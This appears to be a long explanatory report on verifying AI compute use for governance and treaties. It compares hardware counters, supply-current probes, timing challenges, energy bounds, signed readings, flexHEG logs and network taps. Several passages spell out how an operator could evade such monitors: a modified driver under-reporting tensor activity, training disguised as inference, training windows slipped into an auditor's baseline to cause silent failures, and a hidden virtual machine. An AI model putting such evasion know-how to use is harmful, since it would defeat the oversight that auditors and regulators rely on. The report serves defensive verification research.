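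It would still reveal something. If the total were 10²⁴ FLOP and a competitor knew that the company had trained on three trillion tokens, the competitor could calculate the model's size from the usual six FLOP per weight per token:

10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 3 × 10¹²) ≈ 56 billion weights

A company might accept disclosing this to a regulator under a duty of confidentiality but not to the public.

A run would also need a minimum length, such as a day. Otherwise, the host could end a run every few milliseconds and use the totals to recover the detail that a single total should hide. The GPU clears its state when a confidential virtual machine shuts down, so the chip would have to save the total first. If it didn't, an operator could erase a run's total by resetting the GPU just before the run ended.

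### What each option could tell an auditor

The following table sets each option against the auditor's three questions. It assumes that the readings are genuine, which none of these options guarantees.

| Option | How much? | What kind? | Which model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings that survive in NVIDIA's "on" setting | An upper limit, from power | Weak evidence | No |
| Delayed and noisy counts, as in *TEEcorrelate* | Yes, almost exactly | Indirect evidence, if the windows are short enough to show patterns | No, though counts may reveal its approximate size |
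| *Penrose* as designed | No total for any one operator | A rough picture of the whole population | No |
| One aggregate per operator | Yes, if every chip contributes | Little, unless it includes application fingerprints | No |
| One total at the end of a run | Yes | No | No |

For the company in the example, delayed counts would preserve some evidence of whether the chips were training or serving, which a daily total would not, but they would also reveal more about the model.

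Confidential computing mode can partly make up for the lost counters through attestation. If attestation showed that the confidential virtual machine had loaded an approved program that could only serve models, this would be better evidence of the kind of work than any pattern in the counts. The program could also compute a fingerprint of the weights it loads, which would help identify the model it served. But the company would have to let the auditor inspect its serving software, and again after every update.

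## Checking counters against measurements the operator does not control

In the example, the counter readings pass through a driver that the company runs, so an auditor who suspects a false reading needs a measurement that bypasses the driver. The auditor could attach its own sensor to the electricity supply, or give the chips a task and time the answer. Either method might show that a reported count is too low, though neither counts tensor instructions.

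### Recognising training from the supply current

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reports tests of a probe that the auditor would own. The researchers clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200, a later version of the H100. They made 1,610 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. Of these, 930 were of undisguised workloads, either training or inference with one of 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion weights that anyone can download, or one of 25 non-AI tasks such as sorting. The other 680 were of training that the researchers had disguised as inference.

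The classifier is a two-stage random forest, like the version Rahman and Tajdari describe for deployment. It was 97% accurate at telling training, inference and non-AI work apart on models not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been 55% accurate.

Training is recognisable mainly by the weight update at the end of each step. Memory speed limits this update, so the chip's current drops briefly. Readings taken once a second can easily miss the drop. The probe can catch it at less than full speed, since accuracy was still about 95% after the researchers reduced the sampling rate 256-fold.

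| Recording | Detected by a classifier trained on undisguised work | Detected by a classifier also trained on the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% |
| Three of the four disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| The fourth disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The fourth disguise, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models. The extra rule checks for the drop in current during a weight update. The researchers added it because the classifier struggled with the fourth disguise, so the rule's success on that disguise does not show how well it would detect a new one. Disguise also slowed training by 28–69% on the four models for which the paper reports the slowdown.

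The inference recordings cover only the reading of prompts. They include no text generation, which is a large part of what the company says its chips were doing. All the recordings also come from one GPU.

### Comparing the current with a record of permitted work

The company has declared that its chips only serve a model, so an auditor could record what serving looks like and investigate anything different. The auditor may then not need to recognise training. Kimpson (2026) tested this approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200 and the same kind of probe.

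The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest, a method that scores how unusual a new observation is, to recordings of this work alone. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for five-second windows from separate recordings of text generation and idling. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows from a separate test day.

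Kimpson then ran the model continuously and set it to raise an alarm whenever three of five successive windows looked unusual. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate mostly reflects idle time, because the chip was generating text for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms during that half hour, but it is too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce 6,300 false alarms an hour.

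The method also depends on the recordings of declared work, which the auditor has to make on the company's chips. Kimpson distinguishes two ways in which bad recordings can cause it to fail:

- **A loud failure** produces alarms during permitted work. When the recordings left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. The auditor would notice the problem and could record the missing work.

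- **A silent failure** misses training without raising alarms during permitted work. This can happen if the operator trains a model while the auditor is recording. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold reduced detection of one hidden run to zero.

A silent failure can also happen by accident. In another test, the recordings used to set the threshold included idling, but those used to fit the model did not. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and stayed quiet during declared work. An auditor can check for such failures by running known training on the chip to see whether the alarm sounds. This check caught the accidental failure, in which the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the known training, but not the effect of the 18 added windows. With those windows, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training and missed only the hidden run, whose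 current looked more like serving. Kimpson therefore recommends that the auditor witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

An alarm shows only that the chip was doing something undeclared. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during non-AI work. This limitation matters less for a company that has promised to do nothing but serve a model than for a cloud provider whose tenants can run whatever they like.

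The approach avoids a weakness of ready-made classifiers, which can fail on new data. Kimpson tested two classifiers published with the 1,610 recordings on the new data. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made this mistake for only 2.4% of windows but missed a hidden training run entirely. Some of these errors may have arisen because the two studies sampled and filtered the current differently, but an auditor would face such differences too.

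Kimpson tested a model with 168 million weights, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, on one GPU. A company that serves many models under changing demand would need recordings of all of them, and Kimpson did not test how many recordings that would take.

### Metering a whole building

The company in the example would need a probe on each of its 1,000 chips. A single meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, casts doubt on this approach. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts continuously, but so do many other industrial sites, so the amount of power does not identify a building as an AI data centre. At the same rate, the 200 undeclared GPUs in the company's second building would draw about 200 kilowatts, which would stand out even less.

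The pattern of a declared data centre's power use may be more informative. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulates the power draw of a data centre with one dominant workload and smaller training jobs in the background, and tests a detector that tracks the rhythm of training. According to Kimpson, a co-author, the detector finds training hidden in declared inference, though so far this has been shown only on simulated data.

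### Timing the answers to set tasks

Monfared and colleagues assume that the operator may control both the host and the GPU's firmware. Their auditor sends the GPU a task over the network, checks the answer, and measures how long it took. A GPU that is busy with other work should answer late. They tested four kinds of task on an NVIDIA H100 and an older inference chip, the NVIDIA T4.

**A hash puzzle** asks for an input whose hash is below a given value. The GPU can only guess, so the average time depends on how many guesses it makes per second:

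average time = 1 ÷ (guesses per second × chance that a guess succeeds)

If one guess in 8,192 succeeds and the GPU makes 1,000 guesses a second, it takes 8.2 seconds on average to find an answer, or 16.4 seconds if other work halves its speed. Individual times vary widely by chance, so Monfared and colleagues advise waiting for at least 20 answers before drawing a conclusion. Each guess also needs about a megabyte of memory, which makes the puzzle hard to pass to cheaper hardware.

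**A sequential delay task** asks the GPU to square a large number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by another large number. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot make a chain finish sooner. The researchers ran 128 or 256 chains side by side. The times varied much less than those of the hash puzzle, and they change mainly when other work competes for the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units.

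A matrix multiplication task measures competition for the tensor cores, the kind of competition that matters most for AI. The H100 experiment used matrices of 32,768 × 32,768. Multiplying two of them takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, or 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak 16-bit speed. The auditor can check the product without repeating the multiplication. For a claimed result *C* = *AB*, the auditor picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes tens of thousands of times fewer operations than multiplying the matrices. A wrong product passes one such check with a probability of at most one half, and all five checks in the experiment with a probability of at most 1 in 32. These probabilities apply to exact arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic involves rounding, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences.

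**A memory residency task** tests whether the GPU's memory is free. The auditor fills much of the memory with random data (60 gigabytes on the H100) and, at unpredictable moments, requests a hash that depends on this data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. In the experiment, a model with 72 billion weights forced part of the data out and visibly delayed the answer.

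The first three tasks run continuously, so they use extra power and memory and slow down the GPU's normal work. The memory task takes almost no computing time but occupies the memory it is testing. A company serving a large model could not spare 60 gigabytes on each chip, so this task suits chips that are supposed to be idle.

All four tasks can provide evidence that a chip is busy, but they can't show whether it is training or serving, or which AI model it is running. All the competing workloads in the experiments were inference. Monfared and colleagues also propose a way to tell from rounding errors which model of GPU produced an answer, but it cannot distinguish two GPUs of the same model, so the auditor can't be sure which chip answered.

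In principle, the matrix task could test a counter reading. If the company reported 10% tensor activity but the answers were as slow as they usually are at 40%, the auditor would have grounds for an inspection. The experiments do not yet support this use, because Monfared and colleagues found visible differences in timing but set no thresholds and measured no rates of false alarms or missed detections. They describe the tasks as heuristic indicators rather than proof that a computation took place.

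### How closely energy limits computation

Energy seems better suited to checking a reported total, because every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power meter would leave possible. They start from a simple relationship:

energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The overhead is the energy the chip uses whether or not it computes. The auditor knows only the total energy, and the energy per operation varies greatly. Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. The number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values in the matrices changed it by a factor of 1.88, because fewer transistors switch when a chip multiplies zeros than varied numbers. Using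 nearby or more distant memory made only a 4% difference. The supply voltage, which the chip adjusts with its clock speed, probably accounts for another factor of about 1.5. The researchers took this figure from the literature because they could not control the clock.

An auditor has to accept any total that honest work could have produced. An operator whose declared work used little energy can therefore spend the difference on hidden work, up to this limit:

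hidden operations ≤ (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The bound is whichever limit is lower. The researchers express it as a share of the chip's capacity, which is the number of operations the chip could do in the same period at peak speed in the declared format.

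In the worst case for declared work in a 16-bit format, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden operations could use 8-bit integers, which the chip processes twice as fast. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case was 66%.

These are upper limits that may be impossible to reach in practice, so Kimpson and colleagues also built a schedule that performed undeclared operations equal to 41% of capacity alongside declared work of about 22%. Its energy use would not have raised an alarm. The true worst case for their A100 therefore lies between 41% and 116%.

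The calculation assumes, in the auditor's favour, that the meter is perfectly accurate and that the declared work ran in the declared format. A power meter cannot confirm the second assumption. The figures come from the A100's own energy counter, which the researchers trusted as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the supply would also record the power used for cooling and lost in conversion, which would widen the range.

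The auditor could narrow the bound by rerunning the declared work on its own chips to measure how much energy that work should use. The worst case would then fall from 116% to about 34%, but only if the auditor knows the clock speed at which the company ran the work. Otherwise, the bound stays near 100%. Kimpson and colleagues mention signed clock readings, fixed clocks and a radio antenna near the rack as possible solutions, but none of them is available yet.

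The other large improvement comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful. The lowest energy per operation came from multiplying matrices of zeros, which is useless work. Layers of a real language model needed about five times as much. Assuming useful work lowers the bound to 7.1%, or to 5.9% if the auditor also assumes that the chip was never cold. However, the researchers measured only two configurations of one model's layers and do not claim that all useful work uses this much energy.

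### Working through a cross-check

These figures make it possible to estimate how well a meter could check a counter report. Nobody has published the same measurements for the H100, so suppose the company's chips were A100s and one of them reported 40% tensor activity at its full clock speed of 1,410 MHz.

1. **Convert the count into operations.** The report implies 564 million active tensor-core cycles a second in each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor does 2,048 FLOP per cycle on 16-bit numbers, so the chip did about 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second.

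2. **Convert operations into power.** Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation. The reported work would therefore need between 137 and 273 watts. Both energies include a share of the chip's baseline power, which largely cancels out in the difference of 136 watts.

3. **Allow for overhead.** The A100's idle power ranged from about 60 to 101 watts after an allowance for measurement error, which adds 41 watts of uncertainty.

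4. **Compare with the meter.** Only a total above the top of the range is suspicious, since hidden work can only add energy. An operator whose declared work was cheap would have up to 177 watts to spare.

The next table applies the same calculation to other reports. The third column uses 0.76 picojoules, the lowest energy measured for hidden 16-bit operations. The fourth uses 2.53 picojoules, the lower estimate for real language-model layers.

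| Reported tensor activity | Spare power | Hidden work that could pass, at the lowest energy | Hidden work that could pass, at language-model energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 W | 32% of capacity | 10% of capacity |
| 20% | 109 W | 46% | 14% |
| 40% | 177 W | 60% (all that remains) | 22% |
| 60% | 245 W | 40% (all that remains) | 31% |

The modified driver in the earlier example reports 40% tensor activity as 10%, which hides 30% of the chip's capacity. The meter might not reveal this if the hidden work drew as little power as multiplying zeros, but it should if the work resembled that of a real language model. A driver that reported 60% as 40% would probably go undetected in either case.

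If the single-chip figures applied to 1,000 A100s, each reporting 40% for thirty days, the 22% in the last column would be about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of what it took to train GPT-3. **An auditor can therefore use a power meter to detect a grossly false counter report, but not to confirm an ordinary one.** If the auditor could also rerun the declared work at a known clock speed, the 22% would fall to about 6%, but the clock speed reading also passes through the company's driver.

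Knowing the number format matters even more. Without it, the measurements range from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, a factor of 25. A genuine count of tensor-core cycles would exclude only the top of this range, which comes from 32-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores.

### Whether anyone has tested the combination

Earlier papers have proposed this kind of cross-check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors check whether declared uses of compute add up to a total estimated with power meters and other sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* suggests combining its probe's signal with data from other sensors. No published experiment appears to have done either with hardware counters and an external probe on the same machine.

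Combining the existing experiments would not replace a direct test of the cross-check. Kimpson and colleagues knew the number of operations from the size of their matrices, so they did not compare energy with a tensor-activity reading, and they had no external meter. The two current-probe studies had an external sensor, a Rogowski coil, but it responds only to changes in current, in their case at frequencies above 34 hertz. It misses the steady part of the supply, so it cannot give the total energy that the cross-check needs. A first test would need a meter that records total power, readings of tensor activity and clock speed from the same chip, and a set of deliberately false reports to see which ones the meter can help detect.

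## Designs for counter readings that an operator could not forge

An external meter can expose only gross falsehoods in a counter report. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to prevent the operator from falsifying the reading, but most of their designs have not been built. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. On-chip metering of computation falls into the "requires R&D" group, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

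### Three requirements

Rahman and Tajdari list three things that a real deployment of their training classifier would need.

- **A protected read path.** The monitoring program has to get each value from a source that the operator cannot alter. This could be an isolated area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, or a path that runs only through firmware checked at start-up. On the company's H100s, either option would take the reading out of the kernel driver's hands.

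- **A signed channel.** The chip signs the readings with a key held in hardware. The signature also covers a nonce, so the operator cannot send readings from an earlier, permitted job.

- **Verified monitoring software.** The auditor needs proof of which monitoring program is running, including the classifier's learned settings. Otherwise, the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

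The third requirement matters most if the classifier runs on the operator's machines. If the signed readings go straight to the auditor, the auditor can run the classifier itself. The operator's software can then delay or drop readings but not change them. The operator may still prefer to keep the readings in-house, because detailed counts can reveal a model's design.

### A signed reading, step by step

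O'Gara and colleagues outline how a chip could sign measurements of its own activity. The chip would need a meter for clock cycles or a similar quantity, ideally inside a protected part of the chip, and its own unique pair of keys. It would sign each measurement with the private key, and anyone with the public key could check the signature.

No H100 has such a meter, but suppose the company's chips did, and that the meter kept a running total of active tensor-core cycles across all 132 multiprocessors. One exchange could work as follows:

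1. Before the audit begins, the auditor records the chip's public key and its current total, 50.00 × 10¹⁵ cycles.
2. A day later, the auditor generates a nonce and sends it to the chip through the company's network.
3. The chip reads the total, now 58.35 × 10¹⁵. It puts the nonce, the total and its own identity number into one message and signs the whole message.
4. The company's software forwards the message to the auditor.
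5. The auditor checks the signature against the recorded key, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and confirms that the total has not fallen.
6. The auditor subtracts the first total from the second. The difference is 8.35 × 10¹⁵ cycles. At 4,096 FLOP per cycle for 16-bit numbers, the chip did about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that day, or 40% of its peak.

Each field in the message deals with a different kind of failure:

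| Field | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Replaying an old reading | Sending no answer |
| Total that only rises | Resetting the counter | Work that the meter does not count |
| Device identity | Presenting one chip's reading as another's | Where the chip is |
| Signature | Altering the reading after the chip signs it | Altering it before the chip signs it |

The running total also limits what the company can hide by blocking readings. If the company blocks the auditor's requests for a week, the next valid reading still includes that week's work, and the auditor loses only the record of when during the week it was done. The company could instead claim that the chip had failed and block its readings permanently, so the auditor would need to inspect chips reported as failed.

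The counter has to keep its total when it loses power, or the operator could reset it by unplugging the machine. It also needs enough bits, because at full activity a 64-bit register would overflow and restart from zero after about two years and five months.

None of these fields would reveal the 200 undeclared GPUs in the company's second building. O'Gara and colleagues treat this selective reporting as a separate problem, which an auditor could address by verifying which chips are connected. One option is to encrypt all traffic between chips and give the keys only to chips in an approved cluster. The undeclared GPUs then could not join a training run on the declared ones. An operator could still train a model using only older chips that lack this feature.

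Hash-linked records can show an auditor whether anyone has edited a reading after it was stored. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so a change to Tuesday's reading would alter every later hash, and an auditor who kept only Friday's hash could detect it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests a log of this general kind, to which serving software would add a summary of its work at regular intervals. Such a log protects a reading only after it has been recorded. If a modified driver changes 40% to 10% before the reading enters the log, the log will preserve the false 10%.

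### Adding up the compute behind a model

A signed total covers one chip, but rules on training compute apply to a whole model, which may have been trained on thousands of chips. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which adds two parts to an AI chip. A small *guarantee processor* collects data about the chip's work and checks whether that work follows an agreed rule. A *secure enclosure* shows evidence of physical tampering or disables the chip in response.

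The guarantee processor could use five data sources: performance counters, the chip's memory, the instructions sent to the chip, its network traffic and its power use. An operator would have to falsify all of them consistently to avoid detection. In the most secure version, everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through a component called an Interlock, which the guarantee processor can read directly.

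The Interlock lets an auditor treat the AI chip as a black box, but the performance counters are on the chip, so an auditor who does not trust the chip has no reason to trust its counts. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that the guarantee processor recompute a random part of the results. Checking the work of one of the 192 multiprocessors on a Blackwell chip would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

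Their method of counting FLOP is meant to catch a developer who presents one large training run as several small, unrelated ones. Each Interlock keeps a log with an entry for every chip whose work could have contributed to the data it now holds. The log follows three rules:

1. When a chip starts, its Interlock creates a new session number with a count of zero. The chip must first have been off long enough to lose any stored data.
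2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the Interlock attaches its whole log.
3. The receiving Interlock adds any entries it does not have. Where it already has an entry, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B. Chip B does 1,000 FLOP and sends its result back, and chip A then does another 500 FLOP.

| Event | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
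|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A does 500 FLOP | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Chip A's next output therefore carries the correct total of 3,500 FLOP. If each chip kept only one total, chip B would have sent back a result labelled 3,000. Chip A would have added this to its own total, counting its first 2,000 FLOP twice and ending with 5,500.

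Such logs could also help the auditor infer what kind of work the company's chips did. If each eight-GPU server served customers independently, a chip's log after a month would have eight entries and a total of about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. If all 1,000 chips had trained one model together, the log would have 1,000 entries and a total close to 10²⁴ FLOP.

An operator could try to shorten the log by moving results out of the cluster and bringing them back as ordinary data. The Interlock would therefore record a hash of all outside data. The data would be acceptable if an auditor had inspected it and confirmed, for example, that people had written it. Otherwise, a rule could require a delay between recording the hash and using the data. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP per run and the delay is three months, so a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by restarting from saved results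 would need at least 30 months.

A log with a million entries would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange. Because a chip can keep computing while it sends data, the log has to include an allowance for that work, and the Interlock stops the transmission if the chip exceeds the allowance.

The total is the compute that *could* have contributed to an output. If a chip serves customers for three weeks and then trains a model without restarting, the model's total will include the three weeks of serving. Some relevant work can also go unlogged, such as failed attempts at generating training examples that a chip never sends on. The method assumes that each Interlock has a correct count for its own chip, which might come from performance counters, the programs the chip ran or its power use. Any error in that count would carry over into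 the total.

### Comparing a run with a known-good one

Even a correct total does not show that a chip ran the program the company declared. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses event counters to check this, although its purpose is to protect programs from outside attackers. It records counts while a program runs under secure conditions and compares later runs with this reference.

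Two runs of the same GPU program rarely produce identical traces, because timing varies and other programs interfere. The researchers therefore divide each run into segments, usually one for each small program that the GPU executes, and check each segment separately. They insert a tiny marker program before and after each segment. The marker uses a memory operation that ordinary GPU programs seldom need, so a jump in the count of that operation shows where a segment begins or ends. In one example, the system collected this count along with the number of instructions, memory reads and memory writes, and the markers separated the layers of AlexNet, an older image-recognition network.

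Almusaddar and colleagues tested the software on a V100 and a consumer GPU against four kinds of attack, including Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. In the best cases, the software detected every attack with no false alarms, but the tests took place under controlled conditions.

The software version samples slowly and has high profiling overhead, and many machines block access to the counters for security reasons. A second version, ShadowScope+, therefore builds the comparison into the chip's own monitoring hardware. The paper reports an average slowdown of 4.6% and describes the extra hardware as small. ShadowScope+ covers two classes of attack, both of which make a program depart from its intended behaviour.

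The on-chip version matters for auditing because the comparison no longer depends on the driver. Almusaddar and colleagues assume a remote attacker who has no special rights and cannot alter the counters or the collected data, but the company in the example controls the machine, the program and the markers. An auditor would have to witness the reference recording, repeat it whenever the company updated its serving software, and get a signed result from the chip. Like other event counts, the traces could not identify the model's weights.

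### What billing shows about trust in meters

Cloud providers already bill customers from usage records. They record how many chips of each type a customer used and for how long, along with power draw and network traffic. Ansari rates these records as monitoring that regulators could use now.

Trust in such records rests mainly on contracts. The provider owns the meter, but the customer can compare the invoice with its own records and dispute an overcharge, and the provider has good reason not to undercharge. A company being audited on its own cluster would want a low reading, and no customer would be checking it. Ansari notes that provider records do not cover machines a company runs on its own premises, so the auditor would have to inspect those machines instead.

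Billing records also measure chip-hours rather than computation. Renting 1,000 H100s for thirty days comes to 720,000 chip-hours. From that, an auditor could calculate that the chips did at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, but could not tell how much they actually did.

Intel On Demand is a closer precedent for trust in hardware. With it, the chip itself restricts customers to the processor features they have paid for. According to Ansari, the research organisation RAND compares it to its own idea of *offline licensing*, in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

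In a related design, each chip has a computing allowance that shrinks as it works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. This handles missing messages better than a signed reading does, because an operator who blocks a request for a reading may gain an hour of secrecy, but one who blocks the renewal of an allowance eventually loses the use of the chip. The commercial success of such locks is weak evidence that one would be secure enough for a treaty. A state that might gain a military advantage by defeating the lock would have reason to spend far more on the attempt than a customer who wants some features for free.

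### The dispute over trusted chips

O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers should develop secure chip features now, because new hardware takes years to reach the market and governments may need it at short notice. Signed reports would also let a company prove how much compute it used without revealing its code or data.

Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single barrier would protect them all. The flexHEG design puts the logic in one enclosed processor, which is easier to shield but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest option adapts the existing performance counters. Ansari considers this the weakest against a determined adversary, because engineers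 designed the counters for debugging and software can reach them through firmware interfaces. Ansari would use adapted counters for domestic regulation of cooperative providers, and enclosed processors for international agreements.

Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar 3.7 to 7.9 years for flexHEG hardware built into new chips. Existing H100s could produce signed counts sooner if NVIDIA issued new firmware, but those counts would be only as secure as the protections already on the chip.

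In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues against relying on chips that rival states would both have to trust. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, is concerned with agreements between countries such as the United States and China, where a government might collude with its own chip makers.

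Cankaya's main reason is that nobody can prove a complex chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya also points to three decades of attempts to build electronics for nuclear treaty inspections that both sides could trust. These attempts succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

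The signing keys are another weakness. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip maker's keys, or can certify new ones, could produce a valid report with any contents, without having the chip. The auditor in the signed exchange above could not detect the forgery. China would have little reason to accept that risk if the chips, the keys and the audited companies were all American.

Cankaya proposes to verify the work from outside the chip:

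1. A network tap copies the traffic between a group of servers and the outside world, and calculates hashes of it. Only the hashes leave the building.
2. The company keeps the traffic itself and a description of what each part contains.
3. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random. The company loads the matching data into an isolated set of computers in its own data centre.
4. At least three sets of computers check the data against the hashes and rerun the declared model. The company trusts one set, the auditor another and a third party the last.
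5. The result leaves the isolated area only if all the sets agree.

Both sides would need to trust only simple physical parts, such as the glass splitters that copy light from a fibre. Inspectors from either side can examine these parts because they contain no logic. For the company in the example, a rerun could show that the declared model produced the recorded answers, which a count of tensor-core cycles cannot show. Cankaya regards total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, as too coarse to verify most possible treaty rules.

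The taps in this plan record only what crosses the boundary, so a group of servers could train a model internally while sending out very little. To monitor training, Cankaya would need a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on the cluster's much faster internal links. Cankaya also includes checks on computing resources and memory to detect hidden work, and a trustworthy counter could provide such a check.

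The plan also depends on guards, cameras and inspections of the cabling. Each side needs computers it can trust, and Cankaya treats a chip as untrusted unless the country relying on it made it. A country without an advanced chip industry would struggle to meet that standard. The design reduces this difficulty by letting an untrusted GPU do the heavy computation while a much simpler trusted device checks the answer. The design is still a working draft, and Cankaya lists basic open questions, including what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre.

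Supporters of secure chips have partial answers to the problem of trusting the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne propose open-source designs for the guarantee processor, which inspectors could compare with scans of randomly chosen chips. Several manufacturers could each supply a processor for the same device, and the device would follow the majority. Updates could require signatures from several parties, so that neither a chip maker nor a government could change the rules alone. However, scans might miss the kind of sabotage that Cankaya describes, and Petrie and Aarne accept that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures.

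The case for signed counts is fairly strong when a domestic regulator audits an ordinary company, because the chip maker is a third party and the company is unlikely to have a state's resources. Cankaya's doubts about the chip maker matter more between rival states. But even there, taps and reruns still leave undeclared computation to be accounted for.

Gloria Z gives an example of how even a small share of undeclared computation might matter. An operator whose approved serving software passes attestation could start a second, isolated virtual machine that the auditor never sees. Using 1% of the capacity of a 10,000-GPU data centre in this way would provide 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days. A signed total for each chip would include this work, but to notice it, the auditor would have to know to within 1% how much computation the declared work should have needed. The FLOP formulas that Pedersen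 and colleagues tested were often much less accurate than that.

The auditor could get a better estimate by rerunning a sample of the declared work on its own chips. With the same software and chip model, the rerun would include the same padding and repeated calculations, so its count should closely match the signed one unless the company had left something out.

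## How the counters of different chip makers compare

Even a signed count is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know what the chip counted. This matters most when a regulator audits chips from more than one maker. Suppose the company with the H100s and a second company with 1,000 AMD accelerators both report that their matrix units were 40% busy last month. Chip makers calculate such percentages differently, so the regulator can't conclude that the two companies worked their chips equally hard.

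This comparison relies mostly on the makers' own documentation, which describes what each counter is meant to measure but doesn't show whether the chip measures it correctly.

### What three makers offer

NVIDIA provides tensor activity and related readings through DCGM. AMD describes its equivalents in several documents. *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics* lists the raw event counters on two generations of data-centre GPU. *System Speed-of-Light* defines the percentages that AMD's profiler calculates for a single program, and *List of Available Metrics* covers the software that exports readings from a whole cluster. AMD calls its matrix instructions MFMA, for matrix fused multiply-add.

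Google rents out its TPUs through Google Cloud and describes their readings in *Monitor TPUs* and *TPU Monitoring Library*. The table does not cover Intel, AWS Trainium or Huawei Ascend, which have their own monitoring tools.

| | NVIDIA | AMD | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | DCGM | Device Metrics Exporter for clusters, ROCm Compute Profiler for single programs | Cloud Monitoring and the TPU Monitoring Library |
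| Nearest to "matrix unit busy" | Tensor activity | MFMA utilisation | TensorCore utilisation |
| Matrix operations | Inferred from active cycles | Counted directly, in units of 512 | Given as a share of the number the chip supports |
| Separation by number format | Not within tensor activity | Yes | No |
| Memory traffic | Share of cycles in which data moved | Kilobytes read and written | Share of maximum bandwidth |
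| Traffic between chips | Bytes per second over NVLink | Kilobytes over each XGMI link, AMD's counterpart of NVLink | Delays and transfer rates between groups of chips |
| Sampling | Every second by default, every 100 milliseconds at most | Not stated | 10 microseconds in every second for TensorCore utilisation |
| Who may read it | Administrators | Not stated; profiling metrics are off by default | The tenant, and Google's monitoring service unless the tenant changes the settings |

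Metrics with similar names can measure very different things on different makers' chips. Both NVIDIA and AMD export a metric whose name ends in `PROF_SM_ACTIVE`. NVIDIA's version is the share of time in which a multiprocessor had at least one group of threads assigned to it, even if those threads were only waiting for data. AMD describes its version as the share of time in which the chip processed vector instructions, which do general-purpose arithmetic. For a program that spent most of its time waiting for memory, the metric could therefore be close to 100% on an NVIDIA chip and close to zero on an AMD one. AMD's Radeon graphics cards also export this metric, but its value is always zero.

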